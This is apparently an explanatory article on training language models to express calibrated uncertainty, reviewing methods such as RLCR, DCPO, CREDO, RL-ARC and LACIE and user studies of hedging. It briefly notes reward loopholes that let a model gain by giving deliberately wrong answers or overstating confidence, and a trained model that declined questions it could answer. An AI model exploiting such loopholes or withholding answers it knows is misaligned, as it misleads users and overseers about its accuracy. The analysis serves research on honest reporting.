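Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and states every answer flatly. A developer then trains it to express uncertainty. Three different things could happen:

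- Relabelling: the answers stay the same, but the model now hedges 28 of the wrong ones and 15 of the right ones.
- Abstention: the model declines to answer those 43 questions and answers the other 57 as before.
- Improvement: the model gets six more questions right and still states everything flatly.

| | Right, flat | Right, hedged | Wrong, flat | Wrong, hedged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
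| Before training | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Relabelling | 45 | 15 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Abstention | 45 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 43 |
| Improvement | 66 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 0 |

Each result allows a different headline:

| | Accuracy | Fabrications | Confident errors | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40 | 40 | |
| Relabelling | 60% | 40 | 12 | "70% fewer confident errors" |
| Abstention | 45% | 12 | 12 | "70% fewer false claims" |
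| Improvement | 66% | 34 | 34 | "15% fewer false claims" |

Only the last model gives more right answers than before, but its headline result is the least impressive. If "hallucination" means a confident error, the hallucination rate falls from 40% to 12% for both of the first two models. For the abstaining model, the share of answers that are right also rises from 60% to 79% (45 of 57), although it gives 15 fewer right answers.

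Readers can calculate every figure in the second table from the five counts in the first, so they can tell the cases apart if a developer publishes those counts. Accuracy and the number of confident errors are not enough, because a model with 60% accuracy and 12 confident errors might have given hedged wrong answers to the other 28 questions or declined to answer them.

The five counts don't show which answers changed. An improvement from 60 to 66 could mean that the model gained six right answers and lost none, or gained 16 and lost ten. Comparing the answers question by question would distinguish the two cases. If a model abstains, the developer can ask the 43 questions again and insist on an answer. About 15 right answers would suggest that the model knows as much as before and has only become more cautious, while far fewer would suggest that training damaged its knowledge.

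The test also has to be large enough. With two separate sets of 100 questions, accuracies of 60% and 66% could easily differ by chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. With 10,000 questions in each set, the standard error would be about 0.7 points.

### Calibration can improve while the answers stay the same

If the answers are fixed, better calibration can't change accuracy. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers it had already given. Damani and colleagues also kept the answers fixed, but did no further training. They had a model write several analyses of its uncertainty about each answer and averaged the resulting confidence figures. The Brier score improved modestly as they added analyses.

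Faithful Uncertainty Tuning is meant to achieve the same separation in a model that writes a new answer each time. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes its training data as a relabelling of the model's own samples, so a model that reproduced the data perfectly would be as accurate as before. A fine-tuned model reproduces the data only approximately, which is why accuracy fell slightly in the tests described earlier.

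Accuracy can also rise while calibration gets worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to more than 98%, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

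### A proof that the two goals conflict

When a developer trains answers and confidence together, one could interfere with the other. Ma and colleagues offer a proof that this happens in overconfident models.

The proof compares two gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to adjust a model's weights to improve some quantity fastest. One gradient improves accuracy on a question, meaning the chance that the model's response is right. The other improves calibration, by reducing a loss that depends on the gap between this chance and the model's average confidence. The proof makes two main assumptions about the model:

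- Its average confidence on the question is higher than its accuracy.
- Its right responses tend to carry more confidence than its wrong ones.

The overlap between the two gradients is then

overlap = −(slope of the calibration loss) × covariance of correctness and confidence

The slope is positive because the model is overconfident, and the covariance is positive by the second assumption. The overlap is therefore negative, so an update that helps one goal hurts the other. (The overlap is an inner product under the Fisher metric, which measures a change in the weights by how much it changes the model's responses.)

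Suppose half of a model's responses to a question are right and have 90% confidence, and the other half are wrong and have 70%. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 80%. If training raises accuracy to 60% by making the right responses more common, average confidence also rises, to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%. Making the 90% responses less common would lower average confidence, but it would also lower accuracy, because those are the right responses.

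However, the same example shows a weakness in the proof. Confidence was 30 points above accuracy before training and only 22 points above it afterwards, so raising accuracy made the model better calibrated. The proof's conclusion is the opposite because the calibration gradient in the proof is calculated as if accuracy had stayed at 50%, in which case 82% confidence would be worse calibrated than 80%.

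The calibration loss depends on accuracy too, so a full calculation has to include the change in accuracy. With squared error as the loss, the overlap becomes

overlap = 2 × (confidence − accuracy) × (variance of correctness − covariance of correctness and confidence)

This is positive for any overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because confidence between 0 and 1 can't vary with correctness more strongly than correctness itself does. The proof covers only training that pulls confidence towards an accuracy figure it treats as fixed, so it doesn't show that accuracy and calibration conflict in general.

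It also doesn't directly describe RLCR, the reward that subtracts a squared error from the correctness score, because RLCR compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome. In the example, the squared error is 0.01 for a right response and 0.49 for a wrong one, so the calibration term also rewards right responses more. If all the confidence figures were low, say 30% for right responses and 20% for wrong ones, the calibration term would reward wrong responses more, but the full reward would still be higher for right responses (0.51) than for wrong ones (−0.04).

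The accuracy and confidence goals could still interfere in practice, because both act on the same weights and the rewards for individual responses are noisy. Experiments are needed to determine whether confidence training lowers accuracy.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, divides each response into two parts. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, and then its confidence. Each part has its own reward:

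answer reward = 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

confidence reward = −|stated confidence − target|

As in CalibSFT, the target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the response's own outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If six of a group's eight responses are right, the target is 87.5% for each right response and 37.5% for each wrong one.

The answer reward applies only to the words before the marker, and the confidence reward applies only to those after it. A response can therefore get credit for a right answer and a penalty for a poor statement of confidence. The separation is incomplete because both updates change the same weights.

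The confidence reward is flawed because it uses absolute distance, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the model can't tell its six right responses from its two wrong ones, it should report 75% confidence. But 87.5% is closer on average to the eight targets (0.125 away, against 0.1875), so the reward encourages the model to overstate its confidence.

These are the main results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems:

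| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness only, confidence taken from the probability of its text | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Trained for correctness only, asked to state its confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO with the two rewards combined | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO was as accurate as training for correctness alone and much better calibrated. Ma and colleagues argue that RLCR gives up accuracy for calibration, since it scored 3.9 points below the first row. But most of that gap disappears when RLCR is compared with the second row. The first two rows are for the same kind of training, except that in the second the model was asked to state its confidence, which alone lowered its accuracy by 3 points.

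Compared with that second row, RLCR was more accurate on three of the five sets and less accurate on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The 7.2-point gap on AIME 2024 is about two problems, but this set counts as much in the average as one with 500 problems.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B are better evidence that RLCR can reduce accuracy. On the set of 500 problems, the model got 28.8% right after RLCR, 36.3% after training for correctness only, and 36.5% after DCPO. A gap of more than 7 points on 500 problems is unlikely to be due to chance.

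In the last row of the table, combining the rewards lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the calibration error. This supports separating the rewards, but it does not support a simple trade-off between accuracy and calibration, in which calibration should have improved as accuracy fell.

### CREDO: a gain in both

Fan and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B three times with each of the same methods. Accuracy in mathematics was 70.6% with correctness-only training, 68.2% with RLCR and 72.2% with DCPO. In programming, the figures were 58.1%, 55.3% and 57.6%. This supports the finding that DCPO lowers accuracy little or not at all and RLCR lowers it by a few points. However, DCPO's calibration error was higher than RLCR's in both mathematics (0.217 against 0.159) and programming (0.153 against 0.075).

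Their own method, CREDO, is the one that takes confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens. It also uses the confidence to help the model learn better answers. A right answer that the model doubted, or a wrong one it was sure of, gets more weight in training than an answer that turned out as expected:

weight = 1 + κ × (|outcome − confidence| − the group's average for this gap)

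For mathematics, κ is 0.25, and the weight must stay between 0.5 and 2. A right answer with 20% confidence has a gap of 0.8. If the average gap in its group is 0.3, its weight is 1 + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.125.

These are the accuracies in mathematics for models of three sizes, with one training run each:

| | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.0% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
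| RLCR | 49.4% | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| DCPO | 50.1% | 65.1% | 71.5% |
| CREDO | 51.4% | 68.9% | 75.3% |

CREDO was the most accurate at every model size and also had the lowest calibration error. For the largest model, its error was 0.094, compared with 0.174 for correctness-only training. RLCR lost accuracy only in the largest model, and in the smallest it was 3.4 points more accurate than correctness-only training. Any conflict between accuracy and calibration therefore seems to depend on the model and the training run.

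CREDO seems to have made the model more accurate because training used the model's confidence, both in the weighting and in the written analysis of uncertainty; better calibration alone does not explain the gain. Removing the weighting lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1% in mathematics, close to the 71.7% for correctness-only training, and from 61.4% to 57.2% in programming. Removing the written analysis had a similar effect.

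The weighting helped less for models that state their confidence as text. Adding it to RLCR raised accuracy in mathematics from 68.2% to 70.1%, still below correctness-only training, and adding it to DCPO made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that these models use only a few confidence values, so many responses get the same weight.

### RL-ARC: small losses, and a test on facts

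Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. They start from RLCR's reward and subtract an extra penalty:

- for a right answer, λ₁ × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²
- for a wrong answer, λ₂ × (reasoning confidence)²

The model therefore gets the highest reward for a right answer when it is confident in both the answer and the reasoning. But with this penalty, stating the true probability no longer maximizes the expected reward. For example, if λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 48%. Lowering stated confidence in this way may help on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident.

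Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and also tested them on six other datasets, three of reasoning and three of factual questions. These are the average accuracies:

| | Original model | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| Mathematics: Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Mathematics: Llama 8B | 33.2% | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
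| Other datasets: Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Other datasets: Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Other datasets: Llama 8B | 46.0% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% |

In mathematics, RL-ARC lowered the accuracy of the two Qwen models by less than half a point compared with correctness-only training, but it lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 2.8 points. This Llama model had already been trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. RL-ARC had a lower calibration error than the other two methods in every row.

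#### How far the studies are comparable

The studies of DCPO and CREDO are the easiest to compare because both trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of mathematics problems, and their tests overlap. However, Ma and colleagues limited responses in training to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Fan and colleagues allowed 8,192 in mathematics. Lee and Lee used a different training set and found that RLCR lowered the same model's accuracy in mathematics by only 0.6 points.

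Damani and colleagues also found a loss of less than one point, both in mathematics and on HotpotQA. Across these studies, models trained with RLCR lost between zero and about 7 points of accuracy compared with correctness-only training, though a few gained. A developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

Results in mathematics and programming may also not carry over to factual questions, where a model has less chance to check its own answer. Of these three studies, only Lee and Lee's includes questions that test factual recall. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages over SimpleQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA were:

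| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.1% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Correctness only | 40.3% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 40.2% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 41.2% | 0.19 | 0.54 |

If the models answered every question, RL-ARC reduced wrong answers from about 61 in 100 to 59, while the calibration error fell by two thirds. This is very close to pure relabelling, in which stated confidence changes but accuracy doesn't. The AUROC of 0.54 means that the new confidence figures hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, so they are of little help in finding errors. Training mostly lowered the model's confidence overall, which is appropriate for a model that gets three in five of these questions wrong.

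### Choosing among several answers

A developer can also use stated confidence to pick a better answer, which can directly reduce the number of false claims. In ordinary majority voting, the model answers the same question several times and the developer takes the most common answer. Confidence-weighted voting does the same but counts each answer in proportion to its stated confidence.

Suppose a model gives Rory Byrne's year of birth five times. It outputs 1949 three times, with 20% confidence each time, and 1944 twice, with 45% confidence each time. A majority vote picks 1949, but a vote weighted by confidence picks 1944, the right year, by 0.9 to 0.6.

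Damani and colleagues tried confidence-weighted voting with the RLCR model they had trained on HotpotQA. Averaged over seven datasets, it was more accurate than majority voting, choosing the most confident answer, and two methods that used the probability of the generated text. They drew all the answers from the RLCR model, so the comparison shows that the model's confidence is useful for voting, but not that confidence-weighted voting would beat a vote among answers from a model trained only for correctness.

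Weighting votes by confidence improves the answers the user reads. In the example with 100 questions, it would turn some of the 40 wrong answers into right ones. But it takes several times as much computation, and the model has to give the right answer at least once. If it gives the same wrong birthday every time, no weighting can help. Weighting also adds nothing if the model attaches the same confidence to every answer, because the result is then the same as a majority vote.

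### Changing the response to unfamiliar questions

Fine-tuning can also affect how often a model makes false claims by changing how it responds to questions it can't answer. Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses in its unfamiliar training examples. The model learns to produce plausible facts if those training responses are specific facts it never learned in pretraining, and learns to answer "I don't know" if that is the response it was trained on.

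This suggests a fairly easy way to reduce fabrications. The developer finds the training questions that the model can't answer and replaces their reference answers with an admission of ignorance. LoGU later applied a similar idea to individual claims in long texts. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, by contrast, teaches the model to keep guessing but to hedge its guesses.

The replacement method produces the abstention case from the example with 100 questions. The model makes fewer false claims, but it doesn't learn any new facts, and it will probably withhold some answers it would have got right. Asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer would show how many.

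### Side effects

Training can make a model hedge correct answers. In the relabelling case, it hedges 15 of its 60 correct answers, or 25%. This hedging doesn't lower accuracy, so a developer has to report it separately.

Confidence training can also damage other abilities. The clearest case is the warm-up that Damani and colleagues used before RLCR. Outside mathematics, the warm-up left the model 8.7 points less accurate than one trained only for correctness.

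Teaching confidence after the other training avoids stale labels, but it can also reduce accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained confidence off-policy, on responses the current model had not generated, accuracy in mathematics was 56.3%, compared with 60.8% for DCPO. They attribute this to interference with the reasoning the model had already learned. Another possible cause is that their only reward at this stage was the Brier score, which can reward a model for giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Holding the answers fixed while training confidence would be safer.

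Training for correctness alone also has side effects, so it isn't a neutral baseline. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy outside mathematics from 51.4% to 47.2%, whereas accuracy was 51.6% with RL-ARC. Lee and Lee saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and tested it on mathematics and factual questions. Accuracy fell from 45.4% to 39.5% with correctness-only training but stayed at 45.4% with RL-ARC. In these cases, rewarding calibrated confidence seems to have preserved the models' other abilities, though it is unclear why.

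Training a model to express uncertainty could also make its responses longer, but DCPO's responses averaged 1,292 tokens, compared with 1,300 after correctness-only training. These tests cover mathematics, programming, reasoning and factual questions, so they don't show whether the training made the model worse at conversation or writing.

### What published figures for commercial models can show

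Companies sometimes publish accuracy, error and abstention rates for their models without saying how they trained them. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied Kalai and colleagues' paper, gives a useful example from SimpleQA. The models are old now, but the pattern is unusually clear:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
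| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors and got slightly fewer questions right. This difference comes mostly from abstention, and a leaderboard that ranked the models by accuracy would still have put the older model first. The newer model answered only about half the questions, but it chose well which ones to decline. If the older model had declined half the questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen from 24% to about 12%.

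The figures can't show what caused the change, because the two models may differ in their pretraining data, fine-tuning examples and rewards, and any of these could affect how often a model guesses. SimpleQA's grading also ignores hedges, so the 26% could be unhedged errors, hedged errors or a mixture.

A company would have to publish results for two versions of one model that differ only in confidence training to show that the training changed factual accuracy. An outside researcher can still test whether a released model's caution was justified by asking it the questions it declined and insisting on an answer. If it gets few of them right, the caution was justified. The researcher should switch off web search, because otherwise a correct answer, such as a person's birthday, could come from the search instead of from what the model learned in training.

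## Testing what hedges do to readers

A well-placed hedge is useless if the reader ignores it, and a misplaced one can make the reader discard a correct answer. Good reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting or checking wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Without hedges, its readers accept 90% of the answers, right or wrong. After it learns to hedge, they accept only 60 answers in total, which could happen in two ways:

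| | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | All accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 54 | 36 | 90 | 58 |
| Readers trust every answer less | 36 | 24 | 60 | 52 |
| Readers trust selectively | 50 | 10 | 60 | 80 |

Overall trust falls by the same amount in the second and third rows, but readers' judgement improves only in the third. A simple measure of judgement is the share of right answers readers accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. It is zero in the first two rows and 58 percentage points in the third.

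Readers in the middle row accept 12 fewer errors than readers who see no hedges, but they also reject 18 more right answers. That is still worthwhile if rejecting an answer means spending a minute looking it up and an error could harm a patient. But a permanent warning at the top of the screen might have the same effect without training the model to hedge.

### Random hedges on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Of these three groups, one saw answers without hedges, one saw answers with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", and one saw answers with impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…".

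The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges carried no information about which ones were wrong. Even so, people who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw none. An exploratory analysis suggests that they still accepted some of the system's errors, but fewer. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. That doesn't prove that first-person hedges work better, because one effect can be significant and another not even when they are nearly the same size.

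Random hedges probably made participants more accurate by prompting them to consult other sources, including links in the answers, where they learned which answers were wrong. Such hedges would do little for someone who had no time or means to check.

### Plain answers sound confident

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to the wording alone. They showed 25 people 106 questions about little-known capital cities, each with the beginning of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's…", but not the answer. The participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

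Readers relied on answers nearly 90% of the time when they came with either an emphatic phrase such as "I'm certain it's…" or a plain one such as "The answer is…". They relied on hedged answers about 10% of the time. A model that never hedges therefore sounds about as sure as one that always claims to be certain. Once a model hedges some answers, readers will probably take the rest as confident, including the errors it failed to flag.

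*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compares models' confidence with their readers' confidence. Later researchers cite it as evidence that people rely too much on confident output. A 2026 experiment suggests how large the gap between models' and readers' confidence can be.

### The same hedge in different places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports an experiment with a two-player puzzle, in which a person sees a target pattern and tells GPT-4.1 which of 24 pieces to place. The person can't see the model's board, so a vague reply such as "I placed the pink piece" could hide a mistake. The researchers showed recorded moves to 210 new participants, who rated how likely each move was to be right and said what they would do next.

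Only 36% of these moves were right, but participants who saw the model's original messages rated them 78% likely to be right on average. The model rarely expressed doubt in its messages, but when the researchers asked separately for its confidence in a larger set of moves, it averaged 55%, close to the 53% that were right.

The researchers then varied the messages. Each group of about 42 people saw one version:

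| | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Original message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

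In the third row, the researchers used the answer key to hedge 36 of the wrong moves, about half of them, and none of the right ones. People accepted 34% of the hedged moves, compared with 59% for people who saw the same descriptions without hedges. They accepted 74% of the right moves, compared with 79% without hedges, a difference that was not significant. With these hedges, people judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board.

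A real model has no answer key, so the fourth row used the same hedges wherever the model's confidence was spread widely over several pieces. As a result, 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones were hedged. People accepted the hedged errors 41% of the time, compared with 57% without hedges, which was not a significant difference. They accepted the 13 right moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% without hedges, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance. People accepted the errors that had no hedge slightly more often, 62% of the time compared with 56% when no moves were hedged.

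The 16-point fall was not significant, but that doesn't show that people ignored these hedges. They rated the hedged messages as sounding much less confident, and the fall could be real in a sample this small. The main problem was where the model placed its hedges. It put 69% of them on wrong moves, but 64% of all moves were wrong, so placing them at random would have worked almost as well. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong moves was 27 points smaller than with perfectly placed hedges, a significant difference.

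#### What the contrast means for training

Poelitz and colleagues set the model's threshold so that it hedged about as often as it was wrong (51% and 52% of the time, respectively). Its overall level of doubt was therefore about right, but its hedges were poorly matched to its errors. Like Model A from the opening example, a model trained to that point could have a low calibration error and still leave its readers worse off than if it had described its answer more precisely.

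Readers also reacted to the hedges whether the moves were right or wrong. They don't seem to have been able to tell deserved hedges from undeserved ones, so the model has to make that distinction for them. Better wording can't replace this ability, called discrimination, and a developer should measure it before paying for a test with people.

Hedges were placed perfectly in one hedged group and almost at random in the other. Trained models mostly fall somewhere between. The relabelled model in the 100-question example hedged 28 of its 40 errors and 15 of its 60 right answers, which gives an AUROC of about 0.73, within the usual range for factual questions. If readers reacted as they did to the puzzle, accepting hedged errors 25 percentage points less often and hedged right answers 38 points less often, they would accept about seven fewer errors and six fewer right answers. This estimate is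 rough because the 38-point figure comes from only 13 moves, but it suggests that hedging with typical discrimination may bring only a small net benefit.

The participants were also judging somebody else's game, and their choices had no consequences. People solving a puzzle themselves could ask a question when they see a hedge.

### Showing uncertainty in more detail

A model can express uncertainty about a long answer as a whole or about each step or word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested these options on 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model. Everyone saw the same model answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each argument, or red shading that was darker on less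 certain words.

More detailed displays of uncertainty did not make people more careful. People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no uncertainty display. People who saw the diagram didn't agree more often, but they made fewer web searches and visited the provided links less. Both the diagram and the single percentage made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

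One possible reason is that readers take a display of uncertainty as a sign that somebody has already checked the answer. A reader who sees one word shaded red may feel safe about the rest of the sentence. However, the groups differed in more than the level of detail. The percentages came from asking the model, the shading came from the probabilities of its words, and each had its own design. The researchers also kept signals that were overconfident about wrong answers, to match what current methods produce. Better signals might have led to better decisions.

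Methods such as CURE attach a confidence to every claim, so the reader of a long text has to decide which of many figures to act on. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that groups the doubtful passages, ranks them and suggests what to do about each one. In a test, 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking worked more efficiently with the interface than with plain confidence cues, and found the work less demanding. The test was small, but it suggests that the software around the model can solve part of the problem.

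### Training on a listener's reaction

Developers can train a model directly on how readers respond to its hedges. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) does this with two models, a speaker that answers questions and a listener that accepts or rejects the answers. Scoring that decision is simpler than scoring the forecast a reader makes from a paragraph, as Band and colleagues' reward, described earlier, does.

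The training data came from 10,000 trivia questions:

1. A speaker, Mistral-7B, writes ten replies to each question.
2. A program deletes the answer itself from each reply, so that the listener has to judge by the tone and the supporting details.
3. The listener, also Mistral-7B, gives a probability of accepting the reply. Anything above 0.66, the median, counts as acceptance.
4. The developer compares the replies to the same question and pairs a better one with a worse one.

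Replies rank first if they are right and accepted or wrong and rejected, second if they are right but rejected, and last if they are wrong but accepted. For a question about Rory Byrne's birth year, which is 1944, "Definitely 1949" would rank last and "1949, but that's a wild guess" would rank first. The researchers then trained the speaker on about 14,000 pairs of replies ranked this way, using DPO, the pairwise method that LoGU also uses.

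The ranking has a loophole like the one in the Brier score. The wrong answer "1949, but that's a wild guess" ranks above the correct answer "1944, but that's a wild guess", because it is better for the listener to reject a wrong answer than a right one. An unsure model could therefore improve its ranking by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. DPO makes this less likely, because it trains on a fixed set of replies that the model wrote as real attempts to answer. But a developer who used the same ranking as a reward in reinforcement learning would have to monitor accuracy closely.

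#### The test with people

Training with the simulated listener raised the AUROC of the listener's acceptance probabilities from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama 3 70B. Training the same models to prefer right answers, without a listener, raised it to only 0.58 and 0.65, respectively.

The researchers then asked five people to accept or reject replies from Mistral-7B before and after training, presented as suggestions from a teammate in a trivia game. They left out questions whose answers the participants already knew. These are the counts, with the last row worked out from the totals:

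| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

Before training, people accepted 84% of the right answers and 76% of the wrong ones. Afterwards they accepted 81% and 41%, so the difference grew from 8 points to 40. This is the pattern of selective trust shown in the first table of this section, and a trained model produced it without an answer key. The test was small, with only five raters, who had passed strict screening. If the sample included replies such as "I don't know", these would also count as rejected wrong answers, so some of the gain could come from abstention.

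#### Abstention and accuracy

On 1,000 trivia questions, the share that Mistral-7B declined to answer rose from 0.8% to 25.3%, although no training example contained an abstention. The effect was smaller in the version of Llama 3 70B that had already been trained for chat, where the share rose from 2.3% to 4.6%.

After training, Mistral-7B mostly declined questions it was bad at; its earlier accuracy on the declined questions had been well below its average. But it also declined some questions it had previously answered correctly. Asked which number-one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the original model correctly named "Upside Down", while the trained one replied that it wasn't familiar with her work. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that accuracy on the questions the models did answer was generally comparable to before training. If abstentions are counted as not correct,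 Mistral-7B's accuracy over all the questions would therefore have fallen.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, a judge model rated 55% of answers truthful, up from 27%, and 90% informative, down from 99%. Refusals generally don't count as informative, so additional refusals can explain only about nine points of the 28-point gain in truthfulness. The rest must come from different answers or more careful wording.

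Training on a listener also affects tone. The trained model gave more supporting details when it was right, but it was sometimes rude. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December", claimed 100% confidence and gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason. An authoritative tone is useful when the answer is right, but a model that is consistently wrong about something will sound just as authoritative.

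### What weakens the effect of a hedge

#### Readers interpret phrases differently

Zhou and colleagues found that participants disagreed most about whether to rely on phrases between clear certainty and clear doubt. This fits the surveys of probability phrases described earlier. A model can therefore use a phrase consistently and still lead different readers to different decisions.

How much people rely on a phrase also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the game in which people either rely on an answer or look it up. They tested bilingual people, 45 each for French, German and Japanese, who answered 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language. Participants relied on emphatic phrases 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese.

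The researchers multiplied these reliance rates by how often models are wrong when they sound certain. For GPT-4o, this gives a 7.5% risk that a reader relies on a confident error in English and an 11.7% risk in Japanese. These are estimates rather than observed mistakes, because the error rates come from multiple-choice exams and the reliance rates from geography questions.

#### Hedges become routine

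Readers may also discount hedges where they are common, a conclusion Rathi and colleagues draw from comparing Japanese and English. Japanese speakers traditionally hedge more than English speakers, and GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, where hedges made up 59% of its expressions of confidence. Yet bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

This is suggestive, but the participants also relied more on emphatic phrases in Japanese, so they may simply have trusted the Japanese replies more. A direct test would give people the same hedges in the same language and vary only how often they appear. The effect of frequency matters because, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with an ordinary ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones may have to hedge more than half of its answers to leave few errors unhedged.

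#### Rewriting removes them

People often ask a model to shorten or simplify a text, and the model may drop the hedges. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. One report listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an abnormality in an X-ray, but the rewritten sentence gave it as the cause.

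Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, compared the certainty of each original with its new version. These are the percentages of sentences whose certainty changed in either direction:

| | Science: paraphrase | Science: news style | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
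| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

When paraphrasing, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a sentence's certainty as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the radiology reports. The Claude model raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve the certainty reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them.

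The percentages depend on a subjective judgement. In a check with 129 people, the raters agreed only weakly, and the judge model matched their average opinion better than a typical rater did. The original sentences were also mostly human writing rather than a model's hedged answers. But I see no obvious reason why a model's own "possibly" would be safer, so a developer who trains a model to hedge should also test what happens when someone asks for a summary of its answer.

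#### Preference training penalises them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses people will choose. Zhou and colleagues gave one open reward model replies to 183 questions about capitals, varying only how confidence was worded. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

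They also looked at the datasets behind this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%), so the raters don't seem to have liked emphasis either. They preferred plain statements, which readers still take as confident.

The difference in the datasets is small, and raters may have rejected hedged responses for their content, since a model that hedges may know less. Content is less likely to explain the reward model's scores, because only the wording changed. The reward model had apparently learned to penalise the hedge itself. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the versions trained on human preferences used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while the earlier versions did the opposite.

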